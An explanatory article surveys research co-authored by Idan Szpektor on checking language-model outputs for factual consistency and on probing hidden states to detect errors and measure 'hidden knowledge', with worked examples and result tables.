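# Idan Szpektor's research on the gap between what language models know and what they say

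## Background: checking a model's output from the outside

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write fluent text that is sometimes false. When an answer is false, the model may lack the fact, or it may have the fact stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and still output something else. A reader can't tell these cases apart from the answer alone. The first calls for more or better data, and the second for a way to extract the stored fact. Adi Simhi and colleagues later labeled the two cases HK- and HK+.

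Idan Szpektor has co-authored several papers that bear on this question. Most have other first authors, and "research program" is a reader's name for the group. According to Szpektor's home page, Szpektor is a principal research scientist and manager at Google Research and received a doctorate from Bar-Ilan University in 2009 under Ido Dagan. The page lists research interests in natural language processing and multimodality, with current work on grounding, factuality and consistency. The ACL Anthology's list of Szpektor's publications includes 17 co-authored with Dagan, 11 with Roee Aharoni, four with Or Honovich and two with Zorik Gekhman.

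The oldest papers on that list, from the 2000s, are mostly about textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Nearly every method below relies on the same task, now called natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither.

### How a model produces an answer

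A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A decoding procedure picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again. Take the prompt "The capital of Connecticut is", and suppose the model gives "Hartford" a probability of 0.6 and "New", the start of "New Haven", 0.3 (the numbers are invented). Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, so the answer is "Hartford" every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about three runs in ten would start with "New". The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

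P(answer | question) = p(t₁ | question) × p(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The model computes these probabilities in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and it turns only the last layer's vectors into probabilities. A fact could therefore leave a trace in the hidden states without appearing in the output. The abstract of "Inside-Out", a 2025 paper listed on Szpektor's Google Research profile, also distinguishes a model's observable token probabilities from its intermediate computations. Later papers train small classifiers, called probes, on hidden states. The earlier ones examine only the model's output.

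The output-checking papers deal with contextual hallucinations, where a model fails to stick to a source it was given. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, distinguish these from parametric hallucinations, which come from what the model learned in training. Closed-book question answering, in which a model answers factual questions without documents or search, tests for the parametric kind. The output-checking papers usually use the term "factual consistency" for whether a given source text supports the output.

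### Checking by question and answer

The first of these papers, *Q²*, concerns chatbots that base their replies on a passage, usually from Wikipedia. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021) reasoned that a question answered in the chatbot's reply should have a similar answer in the passage. Their method picks out the names and noun phrases in the reply and generates a question that each one answers. A question-answering model then answers each question from the passage or returns "no answer". An NLI model compares the two answers, so that "LA" and "Los Angeles" can count as a match. A match or an entailment scores 1, a contradiction or a missing answer scores 0, and a neutral case is scored by the word overlap between the answers. The reply's score is the average over all questions.

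In one of their examples, the passage read "The giant panda is a conservation reliant vulnerable species," and the chatbot replied that pandas "are reliant on vulnerable species". Q² picked out "vulnerable species" and generated the question "What are they reliant on?" The answer in the passage was "conservation", and the question scored 0.

Q² classified replies as consistent or inconsistent with 77.3% accuracy on a set that three of the authors had labeled by hand, using a cut-off of 0.5 that the team says it chose arbitrarily. An NLI model that compared the whole reply with the whole passage reached 65.3%. Q² also records its questions and answers, so a person can see which phrase lowered a reply's score. It can give small talk the wrong score. When a chatbot wrote that purple was its favorite color and lay between red and blue, Q² generated the question "What is purple?", took "my favorite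 color" as the reply's answer, and lowered the score of a reply that had used its source faithfully.

### A common yardstick

By 2022 there were many such metrics, most of them tested only on the task their designers had in mind. The usual test checked only whether a metric ranked whole systems in the same order as human judges did, which is little evidence that the metric is right on any single text. In *TRUE*, Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) gathered 11 existing datasets with human labels, covering summarization, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrase, and converted every label to a yes or no on whether the source supports the entire text. In one summarization dataset, which had expert ratings from 1 to 5, a summary counted as consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5.

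The definition is also strict in judging a statement only against the source. A true statement is inconsistent if the source does not contain it, and errors copied from the source count as consistent, so none of these scores measures truth. The team chose this definition because judgments about what is true in the world depend on what the person judging knows and believes, while whether a given text supports a statement is a better-defined question.

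To compare metrics example by example, the team used the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of inconsistent texts a metric catches against the share of consistent texts it flags by mistake, at every possible cut-off. The AUC equals the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a metric gives three consistent texts scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two inconsistent texts scores of 0.5 and 0.1. The consistent text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Calculating the AUC doesn't require choosing a cut-off. Papers often multiply the figure by 100.

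The comparison covered twelve metrics, with scores averaged over nine of the datasets because the other two overlapped with one metric's training data. Two kinds of metric scored highest. A large NLI model with the source as premise and the generated text as hypothesis scored 81.5, and SummaC, which applies NLI sentence by sentence, scored 81.4. A rebuilt Q² with larger components scored 80.7. The next best metric scored 72.2, and simple word overlap scored 63.8. Averaging the outputs of the top three metrics raised the score to 86.0, so their mistakes were partly different. But all three missed some of the same errors, as when a source explained that "philately" is the English version of a French word and the generated text called it a French word.

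### Training a small checker with a large one

NLI models were known to work poorly on summaries because they learn from pairs of short sentences, while a summary has to be checked against a whole article. Earlier teams had made extra training data by altering human-written summaries, for instance by swapping names or numbers. Such edits produce only the errors that their rules allow, and sometimes no error at all, as when one method replaced "sinkhole" with "water" in a story about a fire truck and a water-logged sinkhole.

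Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, used the mistakes that models make on their own. The procedure has four steps.

1. The team fine-tuned five summarization models of very different sizes, from T5-small to T5-11B, which has 11 billion parameters.
2. Each model summarized a large collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles.
3. FLAN-PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, labeled each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article. This is the teacher.
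4. A T5-11B model, the student, learned to predict those labels, together with an existing NLI dataset.

The range of model sizes in the first step matters because weak summarizers provide the examples of errors. The teacher labeled about 68% of the smallest model's summaries inconsistent, compared with 14% of the largest model's. The full set contained 1.4 million labeled summaries. Specialists checked 100 of them and agreed with 89% of the labels.

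On the five summarization datasets in TRUE, the student reached an average AUC of 87.8. The same model without the new data scored 82.7, the best earlier single metric 83.0, and Q² 77.9. The student also beat the teacher, which scored 84.9 and is about fifty times as large, even though the student trained only on the teacher's labels and some standard NLI data. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the student did better because it had one task to learn while the teacher had many, and because it trained on the kind of text it would later judge. Their controlled comparisons support the second explanation. Switching from tampered summaries to model-written ones helped about as much as improving the labels did, and doing both helped more than either alone, though less than the sum of the two gains.

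### Which part of the sentence is wrong

A single yes or no for a whole summary becomes less useful as models improve, because a mostly correct summary with one wrong detail gets the same "no" as one that is entirely invented. In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (2024, published in a journal in 2026), Cattan, Roit and colleagues break a text into the smallest claims they can. For each verb, or noun that describes an event, their method, QASemConsistency, writes one short question and answer about each detail attached to it, such as who did it, to what, when and how.

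The main example for QASemConsistency is a news story about a man who died in Swansea during a measles epidemic. Tests confirmed that he had measles, but the cause of death was still unknown. A model's summary described him as "a man who died of measles". QASemConsistency splits this into "Who died? A man", which the article supports, and "How someone died? from measles", which it does not. Q² does badly here because its questions repeat the summary's mistakes. For example, one question is what had failed to establish how the man contracted measles, although the examination had actually failed to establish why he died. Over the full summary, QASemConsistency finds 7 of 12 claims supported, while Q²'s questions give a result of 1 of 5.

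Crowd workers labeled 3,098 of these question-answer pairs, and for 27% of the verbs and event nouns, some pairs had support and others did not. The workers agreed well, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of at least 0.67 on each of three tasks, compared with 0.35 in an earlier project that had people highlight wrong words. Across 37 pairs of summaries, differences in the new score correlated with people's side-by-side preferences at 0.73, compared with 0.2 for the older question-based approach. All the methods did well on 16 pairs of biographies, which are too few to rank them.

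Automating the last step, judging each pair against the source, was harder. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported pairs) ranged from 75.7% to 82.4%. The TrueTeacher student's ranged from 57.8% to 71.7% at a fixed cut-off, though its AUC of 82.1 on the news summaries suggests that the cut-off caused much of the problem.

### When the label is the mistake

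All of these scores depend on the human labels being correct. *TRUE* had already reported wrong labels in 10 of 100 randomly chosen examples, and in 35 of the 80 on which all three leading metrics had failed. To look for such errors, Nahum, Calderon, Szpektor and colleagues had four language models, each with four different prompts, relabel 160 examples from each of four TRUE datasets (*Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, 2024, published at a 2025 conference). Where the models disagreed with the original label, two of the authors judged the case again without seeing either label.

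| Dataset | Task | Models disagreed with label | Label was wrong | Lower bound for full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summarization | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrase | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

Some of the labeling errors are obvious. For example, the dataset labeled one generated text inconsistent with its source, although both said that Hillary Clinton was the Democratic nominee in 2016. With corrected labels, GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93. The AUC of DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model fine-tuned on data from the same datasets, fell from 0.84 to 0.80, which moved it from second place to eighth out of nine.

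GPT-4's gain may be overstated. The experts reviewed only disagreements, so every correction moved a label toward the language models' answer, and any mistake the models shared with the original annotators remained. GPT-4 was also one of the four models used to flag examples. GPT-4o was not, and it gained almost as much (0.81 to 0.91), but it is a closely related model. There is stronger evidence that the labels contained errors, since the experts judged blind, and the error rates for the sampled examples are if anything too low. Atasoy and colleagues later found the same pattern in two other TRUE datasets. On one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 87.7% to 96.2% after people reviewed the disputed cases. This evidence is weaker because the reviewers could read the models' explanations while deciding.

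Since then, prompting a strong general model has become a common way to check outputs. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each matched human consistency labels about 91% of the time, close to the rate at which the human annotators agreed with their own majority. Models have been less reliable at writing consistent text than at checking it. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models for long answers based strictly on a supplied document, and the models scored between 29% and 74%.

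### What a source text cannot settle

Every method so far needs a source to compare against, but a closed-book question comes without one, so the usual substitute is a reference answer. Cheng and colleagues built a closed-book test of 2,104 questions whose answers all appear in Wikipedia, which they chose because it is very probably in every model's training data. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% correctly, declined to answer 1.4%, and gave something other than the correct answer to the rest, roughly one question in five. For those questions, comparison with the reference gives the same result whether training failed to store the fact in the model's parameters or stored it and the model gave a different answer anyway.

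Comparing the output with a source text doesn't show where an error arose either. Q² scored its question about the pandas at zero, and would have done so whether the chatbot had represented the passage incorrectly or had represented it correctly and then made the error while generating its output. To tell these cases apart, researchers need evidence besides the finished text, and the model's hidden states are the obvious place to look.

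## Reading internal states to detect errors

A probe converts a hidden state into a score for how likely an answer is to be correct. A linear probe, the most common kind, multiplies each of the hidden state's numbers (several thousand in the models discussed here) by a weight, adds up the results plus a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

In the formula, h is the hidden state, w is the weights, and b is the constant. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 1.5 gives 0.82.

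1. They have the language model answer thousands of questions for which they hold reference answers.
2. A program compares each answer with the reference and labels it 1 (correct) or 0 (wrong).
3. They record the model's hidden state for each answer, at a chosen layer and token.
4. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, picks the weights that best predict the labels.
5. They test the probe on new questions.

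The language model stays the same throughout. A linear probe can do very little computation, so if it separates right answers from wrong ones on new questions, the hidden states must already contain information that correlates with correctness. Researchers disagree about what that information is.

### Where in the answer to look

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the base versions of Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b and on their "instruct" versions, which are further trained to follow instructions. Szpektor is one of the seven authors. The paper uses "hallucination" for any error a model makes, so its ten datasets include arithmetic, film reviews and pronoun puzzles as well as trivia. The models wrote free-form answers, and the team left out refusals.

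The team compared the probes with two kinds of detector that need only the model's output. The first scores an answer by the average, highest or lowest of its token probabilities, or of the raw scores behind them (logits). The second, P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022, shows the model the question and its own proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and uses the probability of "True" as the score.

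Orgad and colleagues read the exact answer tokens, the tokens that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct. Asked for the capital of Connecticut, a model might write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", where the exact answer tokens are those of "Hartford". Earlier probes usually read the last token of the question, before the answer exists, or the last token of the response, when the model may be writing about something else. Across nearly all models and datasets, detection was good right after the question, got worse as the response went on, and peaked at the exact answer. The middle and later layers usually worked best.

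These are the AUCs on TriviaQA, a set of closed-book trivia questions:

| Detector | Mistral-7b | Mistral-7b-instruct | Llama3-8b | Llama3-8b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from token probabilities or logits | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| P(True), better of two versions | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Probe, last token of response | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
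| Probe, last exact answer token | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

For Mistral-7b-instruct, moving the probe from the end of the response to the exact answer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.85. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the AUC rose only from 0.81 to 0.83. On arithmetic, the gains were large for both models, from 0.74 to 0.92 for Mistral and from 0.82 to 0.95 for Llama.

In the paper's main comparison, which covers the two instruct models on three datasets, the probe beats every output-based detector. In the base models it has no lead on trivia, because the lowest token probability within the exact answer detects errors just as well. The probe's AUC is nearly the same for both versions of Mistral, while the best output-based detector's AUC drops from 0.85 in the base model to 0.75 in the instruct model. So on trivia, the probe has an advantage mainly because the instruct model's probabilities are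 a poorer guide to its errors.

Finding the exact answer in a response is an extra step. The team's program searched each response for the reference answer and, if it wasn't there, used Mistral-7b-instruct to extract the short answer. A detector in real use has no reference answer, so it would need a model to extract the answer every time. This seems feasible, since the four models successfully extracted their own answers 95% to 99% of the time in a trial on 1,000 questions.

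### Is there one signal for truth?

If hidden states contained a single signal for truth, a probe trained on trivia should also catch errors in arithmetic. Orgad and colleagues tested every pairing of their ten datasets. They counted an AUC of 0.3 as 0.7, since a probe that ranks answers backward has still detected a signal. Most results were above 0.5, which on its own would suggest a shared signal, but the probes seldom outperformed the lowest logit in the exact answer, a score that needs no training.

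The exceptions were tasks that require similar skills. Probes transferred among datasets that test factual recall, and among datasets that test common sense. The team concluded that models have several "skill-specific" truth signals. Probes also transferred somewhat from TriviaQA to arithmetic, but not from arithmetic to TriviaQA. This result doesn't fit the pattern, and the paper doesn't explain it.

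Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had argued in 2023 for a "geometry of truth" that holds across tasks. They classified statements with a single direction, the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements. *Truth is Universal*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, also defended a general signal but added polarity, meaning whether a sentence affirms or denies something. Part of the disagreement with Orgad and colleagues comes from the material studied. Marks and Tegmark probed statements they gave to the model, whereas Orgad and colleagues probed the model's own answers on a much wider range of tasks. Simple factual statements could share a direction that doesn't apply to arithmetic.

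A transfer can also fail because of the probe itself. Other researchers had found that an early truth probe failed on negated versions of its training sentences. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on negated sentences, and these worked as well as before. The hidden states still contained the information, but the old probe's weights couldn't extract it.

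Even on simple statements, though, the evidence for a single truth direction is weak. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 open models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Common probes gave no reliable direction that transferred, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model directly. The signals for truth and falsehood were not opposites, and statements that are neither true nor false had a separate signal. One such statement was "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," which uses invented names.

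Detectors also become less accurate when the language changes. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained detectors on questions in English and tested them on the same questions in Arabic, and vice versa. The signals carried over for most of the six models, but accuracy fell for all six. These detectors also used attention patterns and token probabilities, so the result isn't about hidden states alone.

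### Sorting errors by asking thirty times

A model that always gives the same wrong answer has a different problem from one that gives a new answer each time. To separate these cases, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and sorted the questions into overlapping types. They then trained probes to predict the type from the model's hidden states for a single greedy answer.

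| Type | Definition | Probe AUC, range over four models |
|---|---|---|
| A: refuses | Declines at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| B: consistently correct | Correct at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| C: consistently incorrect | Same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| D: two competing answers | Correct answer and a wrong one at similar rates | 0.61–0.68 |
| E: many answers | More than 10 different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

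For example, when Mistral-7b-instruct was asked for the only letter missing from the names of the US states, it gave Q 15 times and X 15 times (type D). When it was asked who wrote *The Kill List*, it gave more than 20 names, including the correct one, Frederick Forsyth (type E).

The probes recognize types A, B and E well but are much weaker on type C, the stable wrong answers that a user would find hardest to spot by asking again. The AUC for type C was higher on Winobias, a set of pronoun puzzles, at 0.79 to 0.90. But each of those puzzles has only two possible answers, so "consistently incorrect" is nearly the opposite of "consistently correct", which makes the task easier.

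### Letting the probe choose the answer

The experiment behind the paper's title uses the same 30 samples. The probe scores each one, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the final answer. Orgad and colleagues compared this with greedy decoding, a random pick from the samples, and a majority vote. These are the percentages correct for Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA:

| Questions | Greedy | Random | Majority | Probe |
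|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63 | 64 | 67 | 71 |
| Mostly correct (B2) | 88 | 83 | 99 | 89 |
| Mostly one wrong answer, correct one appears (C2) | 11 | 15 | 0 | 53 |
| Two competing answers (D) | 32 | 45 | 50 | 78 |
| Many answers, none correct (E1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Many answers, correct one appears (E2) | 23 | 19 | 38 | 56 |

The paper's text lists E1 among the categories with gains of 30 to 40 points. This must be a mistake, because E1 by definition contains no correct answer to choose. The full results show the gain in E2, where accuracy rose by 33 points over greedy decoding. Accuracy also rose by 42 points in C2 and 46 in D.

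In one C2 case, the question was which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. The model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once, and the probe picked Blaenavon, the correct answer. Cases like this suggest the hidden states can favor an answer the model almost never gives.

However, the C2 figure of 53% is less impressive than it looks. The random baseline picks one of the 30 samples, so it nearly always picks the common wrong answer. Picking at random among the distinct answers, regardless of how often each came up, would be right half the time when there were only two. The type D result is better evidence, because the two main answers come up about equally often and the probe still picks the right one 78% of the time.

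The overall gain is also small, because the probe does worse than a majority vote on questions that the model mostly gets right. Over all TriviaQA questions, the probe did slightly worse than greedy decoding for the base version of Mistral (62% against 63%). On arithmetic, however, the probe raised the same model's accuracy from 25% to 60%, compared with 49% for a majority vote. Orgad and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic tool, not a fix.

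The experiment has no baseline that ranks the 30 answers by their probabilities or by P(True), a comparison that matters for the title's claim. Without it, the results can't show that the hidden states hold information missing from those scores. *Inside-Out*, the 2025 paper mentioned earlier, defines "hidden knowledge" in terms of that comparison.

### What the probe might be picking up

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that the labels used to train a probe reflect facts about the world, not the information stored in the model. A person with a map can label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false even if the model has no stored information about Bissau. A probe that predicts such labels well tracks truthfulness, but it may not track what the model holds to be true, which is what honesty depends on. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects.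 In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden states of models that read images encoded nearly everything about a scene, including objects irrelevant to the question.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject. For example, Barack Obama is strongly associated with Chicago in training data. This association can produce a true completion ("Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago") or a false one ("Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago"), so the hidden states may look alike.

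To test this, the team blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Detectors identified a Llama 3 model's unassociated errors with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but their AUCs for associated errors were only 0.48 to 0.69, which is close to guessing at the low end. Associated errors made up 16% of all errors, but nearly 30% of errors about the most popular subjects, which people are presumably more likely to ask about.

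Some of this overlap follows from the method, which selects errors that depend on the subject at least as much as a typical correct answer does. But altering the hidden states directly, a test that played no part in the selection, also affected correct answers and associated errors in similar ways. This fits the weak results for type C above, although a consistently repeated error isn't the same as an associated error.

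Haller and colleagues tested whether probes depend on familiar wording by adding typos to true and false statements, scrambling the word order, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on each altered version, so a poor score couldn't be the result of training a probe on different wording. On the original wording of one simple dataset, the AUC for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was at least 0.96. It fell as the text became less like ordinary training data, and it fell about as fast for questions that the model could answer correctly. P(True) fell faster than the probes in this test, so the weakness isn't specific to hidden states. It may also matter less for the probes of Orgad and colleagues, which are applied to text that the model wrote itself and that is therefore unlikely to differ much from its training data.

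Some questions are hard for every model, and a probe could do well just by recognizing them. In *Masked by Consensus*, which shares an author, Yonatan Belinkov, with the paper by Orgad and colleagues, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted one model's errors from another model's hidden states. On full test sets, the other model's states usually worked about as well as the model's own. The models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal about one was also a signal about the other.

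When the team looked only at factual questions where the two models differed, a model's own states had a small advantage, between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUC in a version of the test that also used a 32-billion-parameter model as an observer. There was no advantage in mathematics. These probes read only the question, so they test the signal that exists before the model answers, not the stronger one at the exact answer tokens.

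Outside observers that also see the answer have done well in early tests. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to find the token where a hallucination begins. With the best detector design, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reading Mistral-7b's output did slightly better than Mistral's own hidden states. That result is preliminary because it comes from one training run and only 57 tokens where a hallucination began. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also compared hidden states with the visible text. It predicted whether a response would be correct from the first 48 tokens, before the model had stated an answer. Hidden states gave an AUC of 0.76 and a simple word-based classifier 0.64, but across different questions the hidden states didn't beat a language model fine-tuned to read the same text. They still carried some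 signal about which of two answers to the same question was correct, which question difficulty can't explain.

These studies suggest that a good part of a probe's score comes from recall and from how hard the question is. The best evidence in these papers that the score also reflects something more specific to the model comes from the advantage on factual questions where models differ and from the choices between competing answers.

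### Using a probe in practice

Orgad and colleagues suggest using a probe's score to warn users about unreliable answers or to trigger a correction. The predicted error type could guide the correction. For example, a question the model consistently gets wrong might call for a document search.

A developer needs access to the model's hidden states, which in practice means using an open-weight model or a model the developer owns. They also need a large set of that model's answers, labeled right or wrong, from the task where the probe will run. A probe trained on trivia shouldn't be trusted on contracts or medical notes without a new test. Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so larger models need their own tests too.

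Output probabilities are a sensible first thing to try. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much hidden states add to a detector that already uses output information. On multiple-choice questions, hidden states raised the AUC by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, they added less than 0.005, even though a probe used alone did better there than on the multiple-choice questions. For the Qwen model, the identifier by itself predicted the errors with an AUC of 0.98.

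If the results with outside observers hold up, developers who can't see a model's hidden states could run each question and answer through a small open model and train the probe on the small model's hidden states. They would still need labeled answers from the model they want to check.

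## Measuring hidden knowledge by ranking answers

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), which Szpektor wrote with seven co-authors, compares a probe's ranking of answers with rankings based on output probabilities, a baseline that Orgad and colleagues did not include in their experiment. The paper uses this comparison to define hidden knowledge. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if a score computed from its internal states ranks right answers above wrong ones better than any score based on its output probabilities.

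### From one answer to a ranking

Researchers usually test whether a model knows a fact by asking one question and grading the reply. That reply can change with the wording of the question or the decoding procedure. Greedy decoding can even miss the model's most probable answer, because it picks the most probable token at each step. For example, if the most probable first token has a probability of 0.4 and leads equally often to two different answers, while another has 0.35 and leads to only one, greedy decoding outputs an answer with a probability of 0.2 instead of the one with 0.35. A correct reply isn't enough to show that the model knows the fact either, since a model that knows where the Empire State Building is should accept both "NYC" and "New York City".

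Gekhman and colleagues therefore score a whole set of plausible answers. They pair every correct answer with every wrong one and count how often the correct answer gets the higher score:

K = (1 / |Ω|) × Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, ã)]

Here q is the question, a is a correct answer, ã is a wrong one, S is the scoring method, and Ω is the set of all pairs (a, ã). The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as 0. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order (K = 1) and 0 otherwise.

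K is closely related to the AUC, but it only compares answers to the same question. Recognizing hard questions may help ordinary probes, but it doesn't improve K, because the right and wrong answers being compared belong to the same question.

An external score can use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score can use anything the model computes along the way, such as hidden states. The condition for hidden knowledge is then:

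average K (internal score) > highest average K (any external score) + Δ

The margin Δ rules out chance differences. The team set it with a paired t-test at the 5% level.

### A bus and an engine

The study uses three external scores. The first is the probability of the whole answer given the question. The second is the nth root of that probability, where n is the number of tokens in the answer, so that long answers aren't penalized for their length. The third is P(True). The internal score is the output of a linear probe.

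One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-normalized | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
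| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, which gives a score of 3/8. P(True) does better, but it gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score and ranks "Volvo" below two of the BMW answers. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

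The probe scored every answer below 0.5, so it would have rejected both correct ones if used as a yes-or-no classifier with the usual cut-off. The low scores don't affect K, which depends only on the order of the answers. A random ordering of these six answers would put the two correct ones on top one time in 15, so the evidence has to come from many questions.

### How the team tested it

The main study covers the instruct versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions come from EntityQuestions, a dataset based on Wikidata, and are about who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. The team chose these four relations because the answers are easy to grade and hard to guess. There are billions of possible spouses, for example, but only about 200 capital cities. After filtering, about 1,700 test questions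 remained for each model.

Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers to every question, and a language model judged them against the reference answer. On average, the samples did not include the reference answer for 64% of the questions, so the team added it by hand. They dropped the roughly 8% of questions for which every sampled answer was correct, since there were no wrong answers to compare with the correct ones. To keep the experiment manageable, they used only one wording of each question.

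The team trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. That answer served as the correct example. For the wrong example, the team sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and picked an incorrect answer. This meant the probe trained mostly on facts the model knows. If the team had labeled whatever the model produced, most right answers would have come from questions it knew and most wrong ones from questions it didn't. The probe might then have learned to tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, which is useless for ranking answers to the same question.

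### How large the gap is

The probe had a higher average K than every external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation, and all the differences were statistically significant. On average, it beat the best external score by 40% in relative terms. For example, if the best external K were 0.5, a 40% gap would put the probe at 0.7.

The gap was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and only 14% for Llama. In a smaller experiment with 200 samples per question, it was 12.5% for Qwen3-32B. So the gap also appears in a larger model, but one such model isn't enough to tell whether it shrinks with size.

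P(True) was the best external score everywhere, which means that the models were better at recognizing a right answer than at producing one. Llama's gap is small mainly because its P(True) is good; the probe beats the other two external scores by much more. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training after pre-training may concentrate probability on one answer or reward fluent style over accuracy, but they didn't test either explanation.

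### Right answers the model never gave

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Once the team added the reference answer to the candidates, the probe scored it above every wrong one for 9% of all questions, even though the model had never generated it.

A stricter count gives 7.2%, or roughly 120 questions per model. It includes only questions where the samples contain no correct answer in any wording, the model gives the reference answer a probability below 0.01, and K* equals 1. The probability condition should exclude very few questions by itself, because an answer with a probability of 0.01 would be missing from 1,000 independent samples only about four times in 100,000. Some of the drop may come from questions like the one about the Volvo B58, where the model never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", but did produce "Volvo".

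The 9% is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random ranking would succeed. It is about one in six of the questions with no correct sample. A random ranking would do equally well if each of those questions had five wrong candidates, and far worse if each had dozens. The Volvo question had only four. On the other hand, the probe's correct training examples were greedy answers and its wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, so its training favored answers the model was likely to give. If the probe had only learned to prefer likely answers, it would have ranked these correct answers low, because the model never generated them.

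### Choosing from 1,000 answers

The team also let each method pick a final answer from the 1,000 samples. These are the percentages correct:

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest answer probability | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
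| Probe, reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe's lead over choosing by answer probability is only 1.4 points, and the comparison leaves out P(True), the strongest external score. The 32.0% figure shows how much accuracy the probe could gain if the models generated the reference answers. Adding those answers by hand isn't a usable method, since it requires already having them. For about 20% of the questions, a model generated a correct answer but the probe picked a wrong one. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

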